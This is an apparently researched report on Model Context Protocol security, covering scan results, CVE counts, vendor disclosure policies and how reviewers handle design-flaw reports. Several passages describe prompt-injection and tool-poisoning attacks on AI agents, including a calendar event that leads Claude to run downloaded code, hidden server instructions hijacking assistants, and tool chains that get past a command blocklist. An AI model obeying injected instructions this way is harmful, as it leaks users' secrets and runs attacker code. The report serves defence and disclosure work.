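The July 2026 revision of MCP keeps STDIO. The largest change in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) is the removal of sessions, which applies to network connections. AI Alliance documentation describes a new way for STDIO servers to write logs. None of the five security-relevant changes in Kale's September summary concerns how a client launches a local server. In August, OX's advisory still listed MCP among 13 projects and products whose makers had treated OX's findings as expected behaviour.

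The current security policy addresses STDIO more clearly than it addresses OX's complaint. Its summary of the trust boundary covers a malicious server that attacks its client and a malicious client that attacks its server, but the attacker in the LangFlow and Letta cases was a third party who supplied the command. The policy also makes an exception that keeps a report in scope if the affected SDK code can be reached through one of MCP's remote transports. Letta's attacker reached the launching code over a network, but through Letta's own web interface, so a reviewer could reasonably decide that the exception did not apply.

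The maintainers are still considering the issue. The protocol's security interest group, a forum for discussing threats and proposals, lists process isolation and secret handling for STDIO among its topics, according to Model Context Protocol. Until that work changes the SDKs, each application's developer has to make sure outsiders cannot choose the command, and each operator has to provide the sandbox.

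## How many flaws are found and how many are recorded

Scanners have flagged tens of thousands of possible flaws in MCP servers, but researchers who searched the CVE database for records up to February 2026 confirmed only 24 MCP vulnerabilities. Much of this gap comes from scanner mistakes and from differences in what people counted, though some flaws do go unrecorded, including the one OX Security found in Letta. Some of the best-known scans also could not detect design flaws.

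### What the scans found

The most familiar percentages come from *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025). According to its abstract, the study evaluated 1,899 open-source servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%. Huang and colleagues repeat both figures as shares of all 1,899 servers.

The researchers collected 1,899 servers in March 2025, then dropped every project with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. This left 583, so neither percentage describes the full 1,899. They scanned the 583 with SonarQube, a general-purpose program that checks source code against a list of rules. It reported 277 vulnerabilities in 42 servers, or 7.2% of those scanned.

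Hasan and colleagues checked for tool poisoning with Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan, which works only if someone installs each server and supplies its credentials. They drew a random sample of 83 servers and got results for 73. The 5.5% therefore represents four servers, which they describe as potential cases. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 13%.

Neither scanner was a good test for insecure design. Half of the 42 servers had exposed credentials, such as an access key left in published code. While setting up servers by hand, the researchers noticed two design problems that MCP-Scan could not detect because it reads tool descriptions, not source code. A server for Apple's Notes program needed access to the whole disk to read one database, and a server for the game engine Godot came with automatic approval of sensitive operations.

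OX Security's September 2026 analysis of 15,465 servers mostly covered where servers are and who controls their addresses. According to *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026), nearly 16% of the 5,095 hostnames OX analysed led to machines outside the United States. This matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, but running in another country doesn't make a server insecure. More than 2% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale, so an attacker could buy one and impersonate the server that used to be there.

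OX also reported one design problem, in Claude Code running an old model, Haiku 3.5. A user gave a malicious server permanent permission to read a harmless file, and the server then read a file of secrets without another permission prompt. According to OX, Anthropic replied that an "always allow" permission is documented to work this way. The test covered one product, so it doesn't show how many servers have flaws. Muncaster also mentions a 2025 scan by Backslash Security, which found severe flaws in around 70 of 7,000 servers, or 1%.

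### Live tests and their 68 reports

Scans of source code can't show how a server behaves once somebody has set it up. For *Exposed by Design*, the security researcher Nicolás Padilla searched the public internet for MCP servers in July 2026 and confirmed 640. He tested 414 of them with a program that sends probes and analyzes the responses. After checking the strongest signals by hand, he had 68 flaws to report.

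One was in a document-processing server with a tool that would fetch any web address. Padilla gave the tool the internal address from which a cloud machine obtains its credentials. The response took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggested that the server had tried to connect. Like OWASP's weather plugin, the tool was flawed by design, because it was meant to accept any address. The flaw now has a public advisory, and the fix restricts the tool to approved sites.

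A much more common weakness, the lack of OAuth, mostly stayed out of the advisories. It affected 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%), but Padilla filed only 68 advisories in total, so at least 312 of those servers have none. Many may not need one, since some use other credentials and others may offer only public data. Missing advisories are harder to excuse for 687 tools on the 640 servers. Judging by their names and descriptions, these tools could let anyone run shell commands without logging in. If a tenth of them work as described, that would be about as many flaws as he reported.

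Padilla submitted all 68 advisories through GitHub and gave maintainers 90 days before publication. When he wrote the paper, 19 were public and 49 were still under embargo. An advisory became public when the maintainer acknowledged it or when the embargo ended, so publication does not show that the maintainer agreed with it. Padilla has not yet reported response rates. His early impression was that some developers fixed the problem within 24 hours, others did not answer for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running on a public server.

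He also could not assume that a server had been repaired because it went offline. Between 21 and 24 July, 193 of 464 servers disappeared, most of them probably for routine reasons, and the same flawed code may have returned at another address.

### How many findings survive a manual check

Oliveira and Fiser, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, measured how often an automated scan is wrong. For *Hunt Them All*, they had a language model search more than 19,000 repositories of MCP server code, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. They then asked the same model to remove its mistakes, which left just over 15,000. An agent built on a different model reviewed a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept 438. People checked those 438 and confirmed 93 as exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample.

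In more than half of the 438 cases, the agent had ignored the surrounding code. For example, it warned that an attacker could change a database through a flaw in a tool that already let its users change the database. A reviewer can reasonably dismiss such a warning if users are supposed to have that power. If they aren't, the tool has a design flaw, and dismissing the warning discards the evidence for it.

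Oliveira and Fiser also chose not to count missing authentication, because most MCP servers are known to lack it. This kept their results manageable, but their count therefore omits a very common weakness. Padilla counted a closely related weakness and found it in nine out of ten servers.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, looked for design problems more directly. Their scanner searches for harm that tools on the same server can cause together. In one example, a server has one tool that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, and another that writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write a blocked command into a file, then use the first to run the file.

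The scanner covered 10,121 servers and produced 27,123 findings, of which 8,422 involved a chain of tools. The researchers tried to reproduce 150 findings from 100 of the servers and confirmed 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 chains they tested. When they used only the last tool in each of those 19 chains, the harm did not occur, so a scan of single tools would probably have missed these flaws.

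An 83% success rate would imply about 22,000 real flaws in the whole collection, or more than two per server. Oliveira and Fiser estimate that no more than 8.6% of repositories contain an exploitable flaw. Better scanning probably explains part of the difference, but the two teams also used different criteria. Zha and colleagues confirmed a finding if they could reproduce the effect that the scanner predicted. Oliveira and Fiser also considered whether an attacker would gain anything new. A shell tool that runs any command could easily meet the first criterion but fail the second. Zha and colleagues warn that their total does not measure how common confirmed vulnerabilities are.

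### The 24 recorded vulnerabilities

The count of recorded flaws comes from 24 CVE records that He and colleagues analysed. They began with 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026 that contained "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol". They excluded 72 that used "MCP" to mean something else, such as a kind of chip packaging. Another 11 were duplicates or had reserved or rejected status, eight mentioned the protocol only in passing, and four were incomplete or unconfirmed. Most of the drop from 119 to 24 therefore doesn't reflect rejected reports.

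Most of the remaining records describe familiar software flaws:

| Type of flaw | Records |
|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 5 |
| Other ways to run the attacker's code | 4 |
| Unauthorised access | 2 |
| DNS rebinding | 2 |
| Hard-coded credentials, unsafe web content, slow text matching, other | 1 each |

Of the 24 flaws, 11 were in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in development kits. Twenty-one were critical or high in severity. People have more reason to request a CVE for a serious flaw than for a minor one, so this high proportion doesn't mean that MCP flaws are unusually dangerous.

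Only three of the flaws involved gaps in the protocol. Two were cases of DNS rebinding, in which a web page changes where its own domain name points so that it can reach an MCP server on the visitor's machine. The protocol's first specification did not require protection against this, and the TypeScript development kit originally left its protection switched off. In the third case, a crafted input could make the same kit spend so long matching text that the server stalled. Each of the three records concerns a particular program that its developers could fix, even though He and colleagues trace the problem to the specification.

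The table has no category for tool poisoning or interference between tools, although one record is listed as "other". Some design flaws do get CVE records, however. CVE-2026-23523 concerns Dive, a desktop host that let a link add a new MCP server to the user's settings without enough confirmation. Its developers added a stronger confirmation step. Like each of the STDIO flaws in LangFlow and Windsurf, this flaw affects one product and has an obvious owner. When two vendors' tools interfere with each other, more than one product is involved and it is less obvious who is responsible.

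### Optional clauses and the reports about them

Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, studied the protocol's rules instead of individual servers. They counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 specification: 59 requirements that always apply, 78 requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, and 138 recommendations or options. They argue that developers can legitimately leave out many of these clauses, and that attackers can then exploit the omissions.

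Their main example is the notice that a server should send when its tools change. In the TypeScript development kit, changing a tool triggers the notice. The Python kit has a function for sending the notice, but adding a tool does not call it. A server built with the Python kit can therefore change a tool's description after the user approves it, without notifying the client.

This omission matters less for rug pulls than the paper suggests, because whoever runs a malicious server controls its code and could remove the notice whichever kit they used. The notice mainly helps clients keep up with changes to honest servers, and pinning protects better against malicious ones.

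To find other omissions, the researchers wrote a program that lists the functions in each of the ten official development kits and the conditions under which they run. They then used a language model to check whether each kit implemented each clause, and found 1,270 omissions. When they used a language model to check which omissions would let an attacker control the content or timing of a message, it classed 1,265 as potential risks.

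The second step discarded only five omissions, so it filtered out very little. Human reviewers checked a sample of the first step's results and found that 14% of the reported omissions were mistaken. For the Python kit, the figure was 35%. The reviewers checked whether the code was missing but did not check whether anyone could exploit its absence.

The paper's counts also give little support to its explanation that optional wording is the main cause of missing clauses. If it were, developers should have left out far fewer of the requirements that always apply. Across the ten kits, they left out 47% of these requirements (275 of 590 possible cases), compared with 46% of all other clauses. Yang and colleagues recommend making the most important optional clauses mandatory, but that may achieve little unless the maintainers also test for compliance.

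The researchers sent 26 reports:

| Recipient | Reports | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's private security channel | 3 | 3 |
| Python kit | 20 | 15 |
| Go kit | 2 | 1 |
| TypeScript kit | 1 | 1 |

Maintainers of the Python kit closed the other five reports as duplicates of an existing proposal for compliance testing. The outcome of the one remaining report, to the Go kit, is unknown. The paper does not mention any report that a maintainer rejected as intended behaviour.

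These results suggest that maintainers can be receptive to reports about missing safeguards, but they could check each of these reports against a written rule without having to decide whether the omission was a vulnerability. Someone who reports that a mail tool sends messages without asking usually has no such rule to cite. The issue lists for the development kits are public, so the researchers described the omissions as missing features and left out how to exploit them. One report pointed out that the Python client did not check who had issued an access token before sending it to a server, although the specification forbids sending tokens from the wrong issuer. The maintainers gave that report their highest priority.

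The 77% acceptance rate also can't be applied to the other findings. Of the 26 reports, 20 went to the Python kit, which had only 93 of the 1,265 potential risks, although Yang and colleagues call the reports a random sample.

Each report took about 30 minutes to prepare, so reporting everything would have taken more than 600 hours. Maintainers typically took about two days to handle each one. The researchers therefore stopped sending individual reports and offered their program for the compliance tests, an offer the maintainers welcomed. A shared test can find the same omission in all ten kits and detect it if it returns. The change also means that more than 1,200 findings may never be reported individually, even though nobody rejected them.

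### Why the figures do not give a reporting rate

The 24 recorded vulnerabilities, Zha and colleagues' 27,123 findings, and the totals from the other studies are counts of different things. Dividing 24 by 27,123 gives less than 0.1%, but this figure is meaningless as a reporting rate.

| Study | What it counted | Result | Manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Servers with a SonarQube warning | 42 of 583 | No |
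| Oliveira and Fiser | Exploitable flaws among those flagged | 93 of 2,287 | Final 438 |
| Zha and colleagues | Predicted attacks on one tool or a chain | 27,123 | 150 |
| Yang and colleagues | Clauses missing from a development kit | 1,270 | Sample |
| *Exposed by Design* | Reportable flaws on live servers | 68 | All |
| He and colleagues | CVE records | 24 | All |

Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 repositories contain exploitable flaws, because 4.1% of 19,000 is roughly 770. But the 4.1% is a share of flagged flaws, not of repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 flaws left after the second step gives about 610 flaws. The number of affected repositories would be lower still, since one repository can have several flaws. These figures could also be too low, because the agent may have discarded some real flaws before anyone checked them.

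A single CVE can also cover many installations. The DNS rebinding record for the TypeScript kit applies to every program that uses an affected version, while a scan of servers might count each of those programs separately. Some findings, such as a flaw in a hosted service that its owner has already fixed, would not normally get a CVE.

The keyword search that He and colleagues used would also have missed some flaws, including those whose records don't mention MCP, those that developers fixed quietly, and those with only a GitHub advisory. A later section covers a study of GitHub's advisories.

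The sources also cover different periods. Hasan and colleagues collected their servers when MCP was four months old. By August 2026, the official registry alone listed 21,643 servers, according to Kraishan. The CVE search ended five months before Padilla's live tests. It also ended before OX announced its STDIO findings, and the 24 records do not include the CVEs for Windsurf and DocsGPT.

To measure a reporting rate, researchers would have to start with a fixed set of confirmed flaws and find out what happened to each one. None of these studies does this for design flaws. Yang and colleagues come closest, but they describe the maintainers' responses without tracking whether the reports led to a fix, an advisory or a CVE. Padilla's response rates, when he publishes them, will combine design flaws with ordinary bugs.

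OX Security's STDIO research led to roughly one CVE for every three disclosures, according to the company's totals. That ratio comes from one company looking for one kind of flaw. The disclosures without a CVE include both reports that vendors rejected and flaws that vendors, such as Letta, accepted and fixed.

The outcome of a report can also change after the first decision. Zha and colleagues reported unsafe handling of file paths in a widely used browser-automation server. The report was first rejected as out of scope, but a later patch corrected the same behaviour. Similarly, a reviewer set aside Cyata's first report on Anthropic's Git server months before the company accepted it. A study would count both reports as rejections if it recorded only the first response, and as successes if it looked only at the final code. Researchers would therefore need to record the reason for each decision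 and keep checking the software after a vendor closes the report.

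## What vendors' disclosure policies and reviewers let through

Whether a vendor accepts a report depends first on its disclosure policy and then on the reviewer who applies it. More than a third of AI vendors have no public way to report a flaw, and most existing policies don't mention AI. Reviewers must also handle a growing number of machine-written reports.

### How many vendors accept reports

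Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research company, and counted each vendor once. The sample includes Google, Apple and makers of coding assistants, chatbots and data-analysis platforms, but not companies that only put an AI chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they checked security.txt files (where websites explain how to report flaws), the main bug bounty platforms, search results and the vendor's own site.

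The researchers could find no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%), not even an email address. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but they expect anyone with a flaw to report would have the same trouble finding them. Companies that provide AI models did best, with only 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms.

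Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their policies. Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29 added AI products or flaws to an ordinary policy, and eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.
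- **Silent (115 vendors).** These accepted security reports but did not mention AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Seven of these explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 are the vendors with no channel.

These categories are approximate. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refused AI reports add up to 53, more than the 48 said to mention AI. A vendor may also fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, for example, had no mention of AI in its policy but had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

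### Which flaws are in scope

Piao and colleagues found 140 mentions of AI flaws in the policies and recorded whether each mention put the flaw in or out of scope. The table shows the groups most relevant here. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules, and model extraction means copying a model by querying it.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
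| A broken security property, such as access control | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors were thus most willing to accept flaws that they could describe without mentioning AI. In all 19 mentions of data access, authorisation and authentication, the flaw was in scope. This suggests that a researcher's wording could affect whether a vendor accepts a report. If the helpdesk assistant described earlier gave one customer another customer's records, a report about unauthorised access to data would fit the first row, while a report about the model following a stranger's instructions would fit the third.

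These percentages describe what vendors wrote, not what they did with reports. Each row is based on few mentions, so the 71% does not mean that a prompt injection report has a 71% chance of success.

The policies rarely mention tools. None of the study's categories covers the design of a tool, and the nine most encouraging vendors listed plugins or programming interfaces as in scope only three times. Other policies may cover a vendor's own tools under a product's name. One vendor also accepted flaws in which a model's output changes a victim's account or data. That rule would cover an email tool that sends messages without asking, but perhaps not a tool that only reads more than it should.

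Low pay does not seem to be the main obstacle. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### The reasons vendors give for exclusions

Some policies explained why a flaw was out of scope. Piao and colleagues counted five main reasons:

| Reason | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
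| Too little demonstrated impact | 8 | Asana excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact" |
| Expected behaviour | 7 | Skyscanner called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta excluded issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
| Low risk | 4 | GitHub accepted some risk in exchange for usability |
| Not patchable | 2 | OpenAI wrote that some issues "cannot be fixed directly" |

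Vendors wrote many of these exclusions with the model's answers in mind. Google, for example, rejected jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. That reason does not apply to a tool that lets a stranger read someone else's mail. Vendors can much more easily reject a report about a tool as "expected behaviour", since a badly designed tool does what its author intended. The next section considers whether such reasons are sound.

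Some of the most encouraging vendors would also consider a flaw they normally excluded if the researcher showed real harm or supplied a strong proof of concept, meaning a working demonstration. These vendors may therefore accept a report of a design flaw, but the researcher has to do more work first.

### What leading policies say about tools now

OpenAI's position has changed since the study. In March 2026 it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities, and the first category is "Agentic Risks including MCP" (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are still out of scope, but the programme accepts cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time.

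OpenAI sends reports about access beyond a user's permissions to its older security programme. A single flaw in a tool can involve both this problem and prompt injection, as when an attacker uses injected text to misuse an account with too many permissions. The company's two teams can pass such a report between them, which is better than both rejecting it, provided that one of them accepts it.

Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 does not mention plugins or MCP. It covers the company's infrastructure and code, and every report needs a working proof of concept. In a mode that accepts edits automatically, the coding assistant Claude Code can change any file in the current folder, and other programs may then run some of those files. In the policy, Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on, not a vulnerability.

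Under the same policy, Anthropic can pay $100 for a report that only leads it to document a risk, so a report of a design flaw can be rewarded even if it doesn't lead to a fix. The company also pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. That is fair to the vendor, but a researcher may earn no more for tracing a shared design flaw than for reporting one of the vulnerabilities it causes.

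Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that third parties own or run. It asks researchers who find a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each company separately. Anthropic stated in its September 2025 documentation for Claude Code that it does not manage or audit any MCP servers. As of February 2026, it paid no bounties for flaws in MCP's reference servers, which include the Git server, because it published them as teaching examples. Its bounties did cover the MCP development kits it maintains.

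The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security policy allows for more design findings in one respect, because it puts "protocol-level vulnerabilities" in scope alongside coding errors. When a flaw affects one official development kit, its maintainers check whether the others have it too, so that they can publish fixes together. MCP's security interest group can help a reporter reach the right maintainer, but only after the reporter has filed a private advisory.

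Suppose a researcher finds that a small developer's mail server becomes dangerous when a hostile server runs alongside it. Anthropic's policy excludes the mail server because it is third-party software. The MCP project covers its specification and software development kits, but both may be working as intended. OpenAI would consider the case only if it could harm a user of its own products. That leaves the mail server's developer, who may have no disclosure policy and cannot see the other server.

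### How reviewers judge reports

Disclosure policies leave much to the reviewer's judgment. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, of which 1,400 were invalid. They worked out why reviewers had rejected reports about information disclosure, the most common type.

Several of the reasons reviewers gave would apply to a badly designed tool: the behaviour was intended or an accepted trade-off between security and usability, it was expected of an underlying tool or protocol, or the problem lay in a third-party service. Reviewers also set aside real findings that they considered too minor to act on. The paper does not count how often they gave each reason, and only 9.4% of the reports concerned information disclosure, so it does not show whether these reasons affect design flaws most.

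The sample also greatly overstates how often reports are accepted. About 86% of its reports were valid, because it includes only public reports, and rejected ones often stay private. By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed fewer than 5% of the reports they received before closing their bug bounty.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a reporter's reputation affects the decision. They found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. In 60% of the pairs, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome, and in 25% the reporter with the lower reputation did. In the rest, the two reporters had equal reputations.

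There may be explanations other than favouritism. HackerOne adds seven points to a person's reputation for each resolved report, so success also raises reputation. The paired reports could also concern different products. In the paper's main example, two people reported that a website was open to clickjacking, which tricks visitors into clicking on something hidden. A business application's maker fixed the flaw, while Kubernetes rejected the report because its website had nothing sensitive to click on. Both decisions could be right. Still, if reputation does sway borderline cases, it would matter for design flaws, which are often borderline.

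A reviewer's first label can also be wrong. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* (2026) describes a flaw in a program that runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub projects. When someone proposed a change to a project, the program loaded settings from the proposed files and approved every MCP server listed there. An attacker could add a server to a proposed change and wait for a trusted member to invoke the assistant. The attacker's command would then run with access to the project's secrets.

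Tenable reported this flaw on 12 February 2026. The next day an account called HackerOne Bot marked the report "informative", calling the flaw a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report the same day. Anthropic first rated the flaw low, then medium, and confirmed on 24 March that it had released a fix. Cyata's first report on the Git server had received the same label in 2025. In both cases the researchers worked for security companies and persisted. A hobbyist might have accepted the first answer, and the flaw would then have remained unknown to the public.

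Vendors reject some reports about tools. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether hidden instructions from a hostile MCP server could take over an assistant. They combined 12 frameworks for building agents with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, and 22.9% of the attacks succeeded to some degree. The framework usually made little difference, with success rates between 23% and 26% for nine of the 12. The model mattered far more, with rates from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. They read the frameworks' code and found no deliberate defence against these attacks in any of them. They sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected them all.

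Five reports from one team can't establish a general rejection rate. The 22.9% success rate includes every case in which the assistant issued the attacker's tool call, but the researchers confirmed the theft of a secret in only 12.1% of the successful attacks, or just under 3% of all the tests. A reviewer who wants proof of impact would give most weight to the confirmed thefts.

### The load from machine-written reports

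Curl is the best-known example of a project whose reviewers could not keep up with the reports they received. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), about 20% of the reports submitted to curl's bug bounty by mid-2025 were "AI slop", meaning fluent text about flaws that did not exist, and only around 5% were valid. In January 2026 curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would end the bounty to remove the incentive for poorly supported reports.

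Since then the quality of reports has improved. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, note that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to around 16% by April. Curl's reviewers were then checking about six reports for each real flaw instead of 20 or more. By October Stenberg described the problem as "high volume, high quality". Reports of real flaws take longer to deal with than false reports because somebody has to fix the flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) makes the same point about open-source software generally, where maintainers often do this work unpaid at night and at weekends.

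Duplicate reports add to reviewers' work because people who use similar AI tools find the same flaws. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) cites a news report in which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason. Ding and colleagues point out that a language model can also find a flaw that a developer quietly fixed years ago and present it as new. If no CVE or advisory exists, the reviewer has no record to check the claim against.

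Some maintainers have stopped replying to AI-generated reports. In May 2026, Jacob Bachmeyer wrote on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security, that many projects now discard such reports and that their senders should not expect a response. This is one participant's impression, but a larger study also found that many such reports go unanswered. Bachmeyer was replying to a marketing account called ROI AI, which had argued that software could easily filter the reports. He objected that a filter might throw out a real flaw, which nobody would then fix.

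For that study, Liu and colleagues examined almost 121,000 bug reports filed with 101 open-source projects from the start of 2024 to the end of September 2026. Language models classified the reports, and people settled the cases where two models disagreed. The share of reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The total number of reports stayed fairly steady, so these projects did not see a surge like curl's. One reason may be that the study covers public reports, most of them about ordinary bugs, while people usually send security reports privately.

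In most of the AI-involved reports, a person had found the problem and used AI to investigate it or write it up. Maintainers did slightly more work on these than on other reports, but they paid much less attention to the 396 reports in which AI had found the problem. Fewer than a fifth of those got a reply within 30 days, and 62% never got a clear verdict. Of the 160 that closed within 90 days, 71 had no comments.

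When maintainers rejected an AI-involved report, they said the behaviour was expected in 25% of cases and that the report was out of scope in 23%. They could give more than one reason for a rejection. These figures don't separate mistaken reports from those that found a real design weakness.

### Why a design flaw is harder to get through

Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program generated inputs until something goes wrong. Each report gave the version, the smallest input that caused the failure, the resulting error trace and the few commands a reviewer needed to run to check it. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and had not decided on the other 14.

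Suppose a report describes a hostile tool that redirects email sent by a trusted one. The attack doesn't crash anything. To reproduce it, the reviewer has to install the same host, connect two servers and use the same model, then repeat the request several times because the model may refuse once and comply the next time. If the attack works, the reviewer still has to decide whether the user had authorised the message and which of several companies should have stopped it. A reviewer with a hundred other reports waiting has a reason to close this one as "expected behaviour".

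Some evidence supports parts of this account. In Liu and colleagues' data, the odds of confirmation were about a third lower for reports that did not identify the affected component, and 17% lower for reports without steps to reproduce the problem, than for comparable reports. A design flaw that arises between two tools has no single affected component, and its steps may not work every time. Shaikh and Montaruli's results show that the choice of model can matter a lot, since a reviewer who tried their attacks on Claude Fable 5 would almost always have seen them fail. OpenAI's requirement that an attack work half the time could also exclude some real dangers, because an attacker can send the same message to thousands of people and needs only a few successes.

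When maintainers reached a verdict, however, they confirmed 79% of the reports that came from reading source code, compared with 45% of those from ordinary use of the software. Someone who finds a flaw by reading code often has no crash to show either, so careful reasoning can evidently persuade a maintainer, at least when the flaw is in the maintainer's own code. Most of Yang and colleagues' reports about missing MCP safeguards were also accepted, which supports this, although the researchers could cite a written rule.

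No study compares how often reviewers reject design flaws with how often they reject ordinary bugs of similar severity, or how long each takes to check. The policy exclusions, the reviewers' reasons and the unanswered reports are all documented, but the claim that they affect design flaws more than ordinary bugs is an inference from how such flaws work, supported by a handful of cases.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

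Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. A similar duty applies to severe security incidents.

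The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't distinguish between design and code, so an insecurely designed tool can qualify even if it works as intended. But the duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. Most of the attacks described so far, including those on the WhatsApp and email tools, were researchers' demonstrations, which do not trigger the duty.

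Many tools also fall outside the Act. It covers products that businesses supply on the EU market, which generally leaves out a hobbyist's free MCP server. It covers a hosted service only when it is part of such a product, for example when an app cannot work without its maker's server. A manufacturer that has to report must notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users, but the Act does not require it to request a CVE.

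The Act's broader requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. Many of the 96 vendors without a channel would have to create these if they sell covered products in the EU. Manufacturers will also have to publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix, and report any flaw they find in someone else's component to whoever maintains it.

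## The arguments for rejecting a report, and the replies

Most of the rejections described so far rest on one of five arguments: the tool behaved as intended, the user approved the action, somebody else is responsible, the attack needs prompt injection, or the attacker would already need access. Each justifies rejecting some reports, but all five tend to fail when the reviewer has a different attacker in mind from the one in the report.

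### The behaviour is intended

1. Software has a vulnerability only if it fails to do what its makers intended.
2. The tool did what its makers intended.
3. Therefore the report does not describe a vulnerability.

Anthropic relied on this argument when, as Tom's Hardware reported, it called MCP's way of starting local servers "expected". The argument is stronger than researchers often acknowledge. People choose powerful tools for what they can do, and if reviewers could treat any documented function as a vulnerability, one person who kept filing reports could get a function removed for everyone who depends on it.

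Some reports are rightly rejected. *docs(security): clarify trusted plugin boundary*, a change to the security policy of the open-source assistant OpenClaw, lists reports that the project often receives and usually closes. In some, the reporter claims that outsiders can inject commands through a function that lets the operator run shell commands from OpenClaw's text interface. In others, the reporter objects that the owner of an installation can export a conversation to any location on the machine. In both cases the person giving the command is entitled to give it, and nobody else is harmed.

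A tool's makers intend a function, such as sending mail, but they rarely intend every use of it. One way to test a claim that a behaviour is intended is to describe the behaviour in full, including who can trigger it. "This tool sends email" would look normal in a product's documentation, but the same code may also fit the description "This tool sends your email to anyone who can get a message into your inbox", which would look out of place there. If a vendor would be unwilling to publish the fuller description, it probably never intended the behaviour, even if it chose each part of the design deliberately.

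The first premise is also doubtful because it rules out design flaws by definition, so a reviewer who accepts it has decided the question before reading the report.

A vendor can answer this by publishing the longer sentence and also offering a safer setting. If someone then chooses the riskier setting, the vendor's defence becomes that the user approved the action.

### The user approved it

1. People who knowingly permit an action accept its risks.
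2. The user installed the tool and gave it permission to act.
3. Therefore the harm comes from the user's choice and not from a flaw.

Anthropic gave this answer to the browser security company LayerX in February 2026. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* concerns MCP servers that run without a sandbox and that people can add to Claude's desktop application with one click. The researchers connected Claude to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands on the machine. They created a calendar event called "Task Management", with plain instructions to download some code and run it. When asked to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude ran the code.

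LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A spokesperson told the magazine that the user must have installed the tools intentionally and "granted permission to run them without prompts". LayerX reported that Anthropic had decided not to fix it at that time, and BeyondMachines notes that the flaw has no CVE identifier.

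Anthropic's point about prompts is serious, because someone who turns off confirmation for a tool that runs commands has removed the step most likely to stop this attack. The score of 10 doesn't reflect that, or the fact that the user had to ask Claude to act on the calendar. LayerX argues only that calendar data should not reach such a tool without "explicit, informed user consent at minimum once". On Anthropic's account the user had consented once, so the disagreement is about whether that consent was informed.

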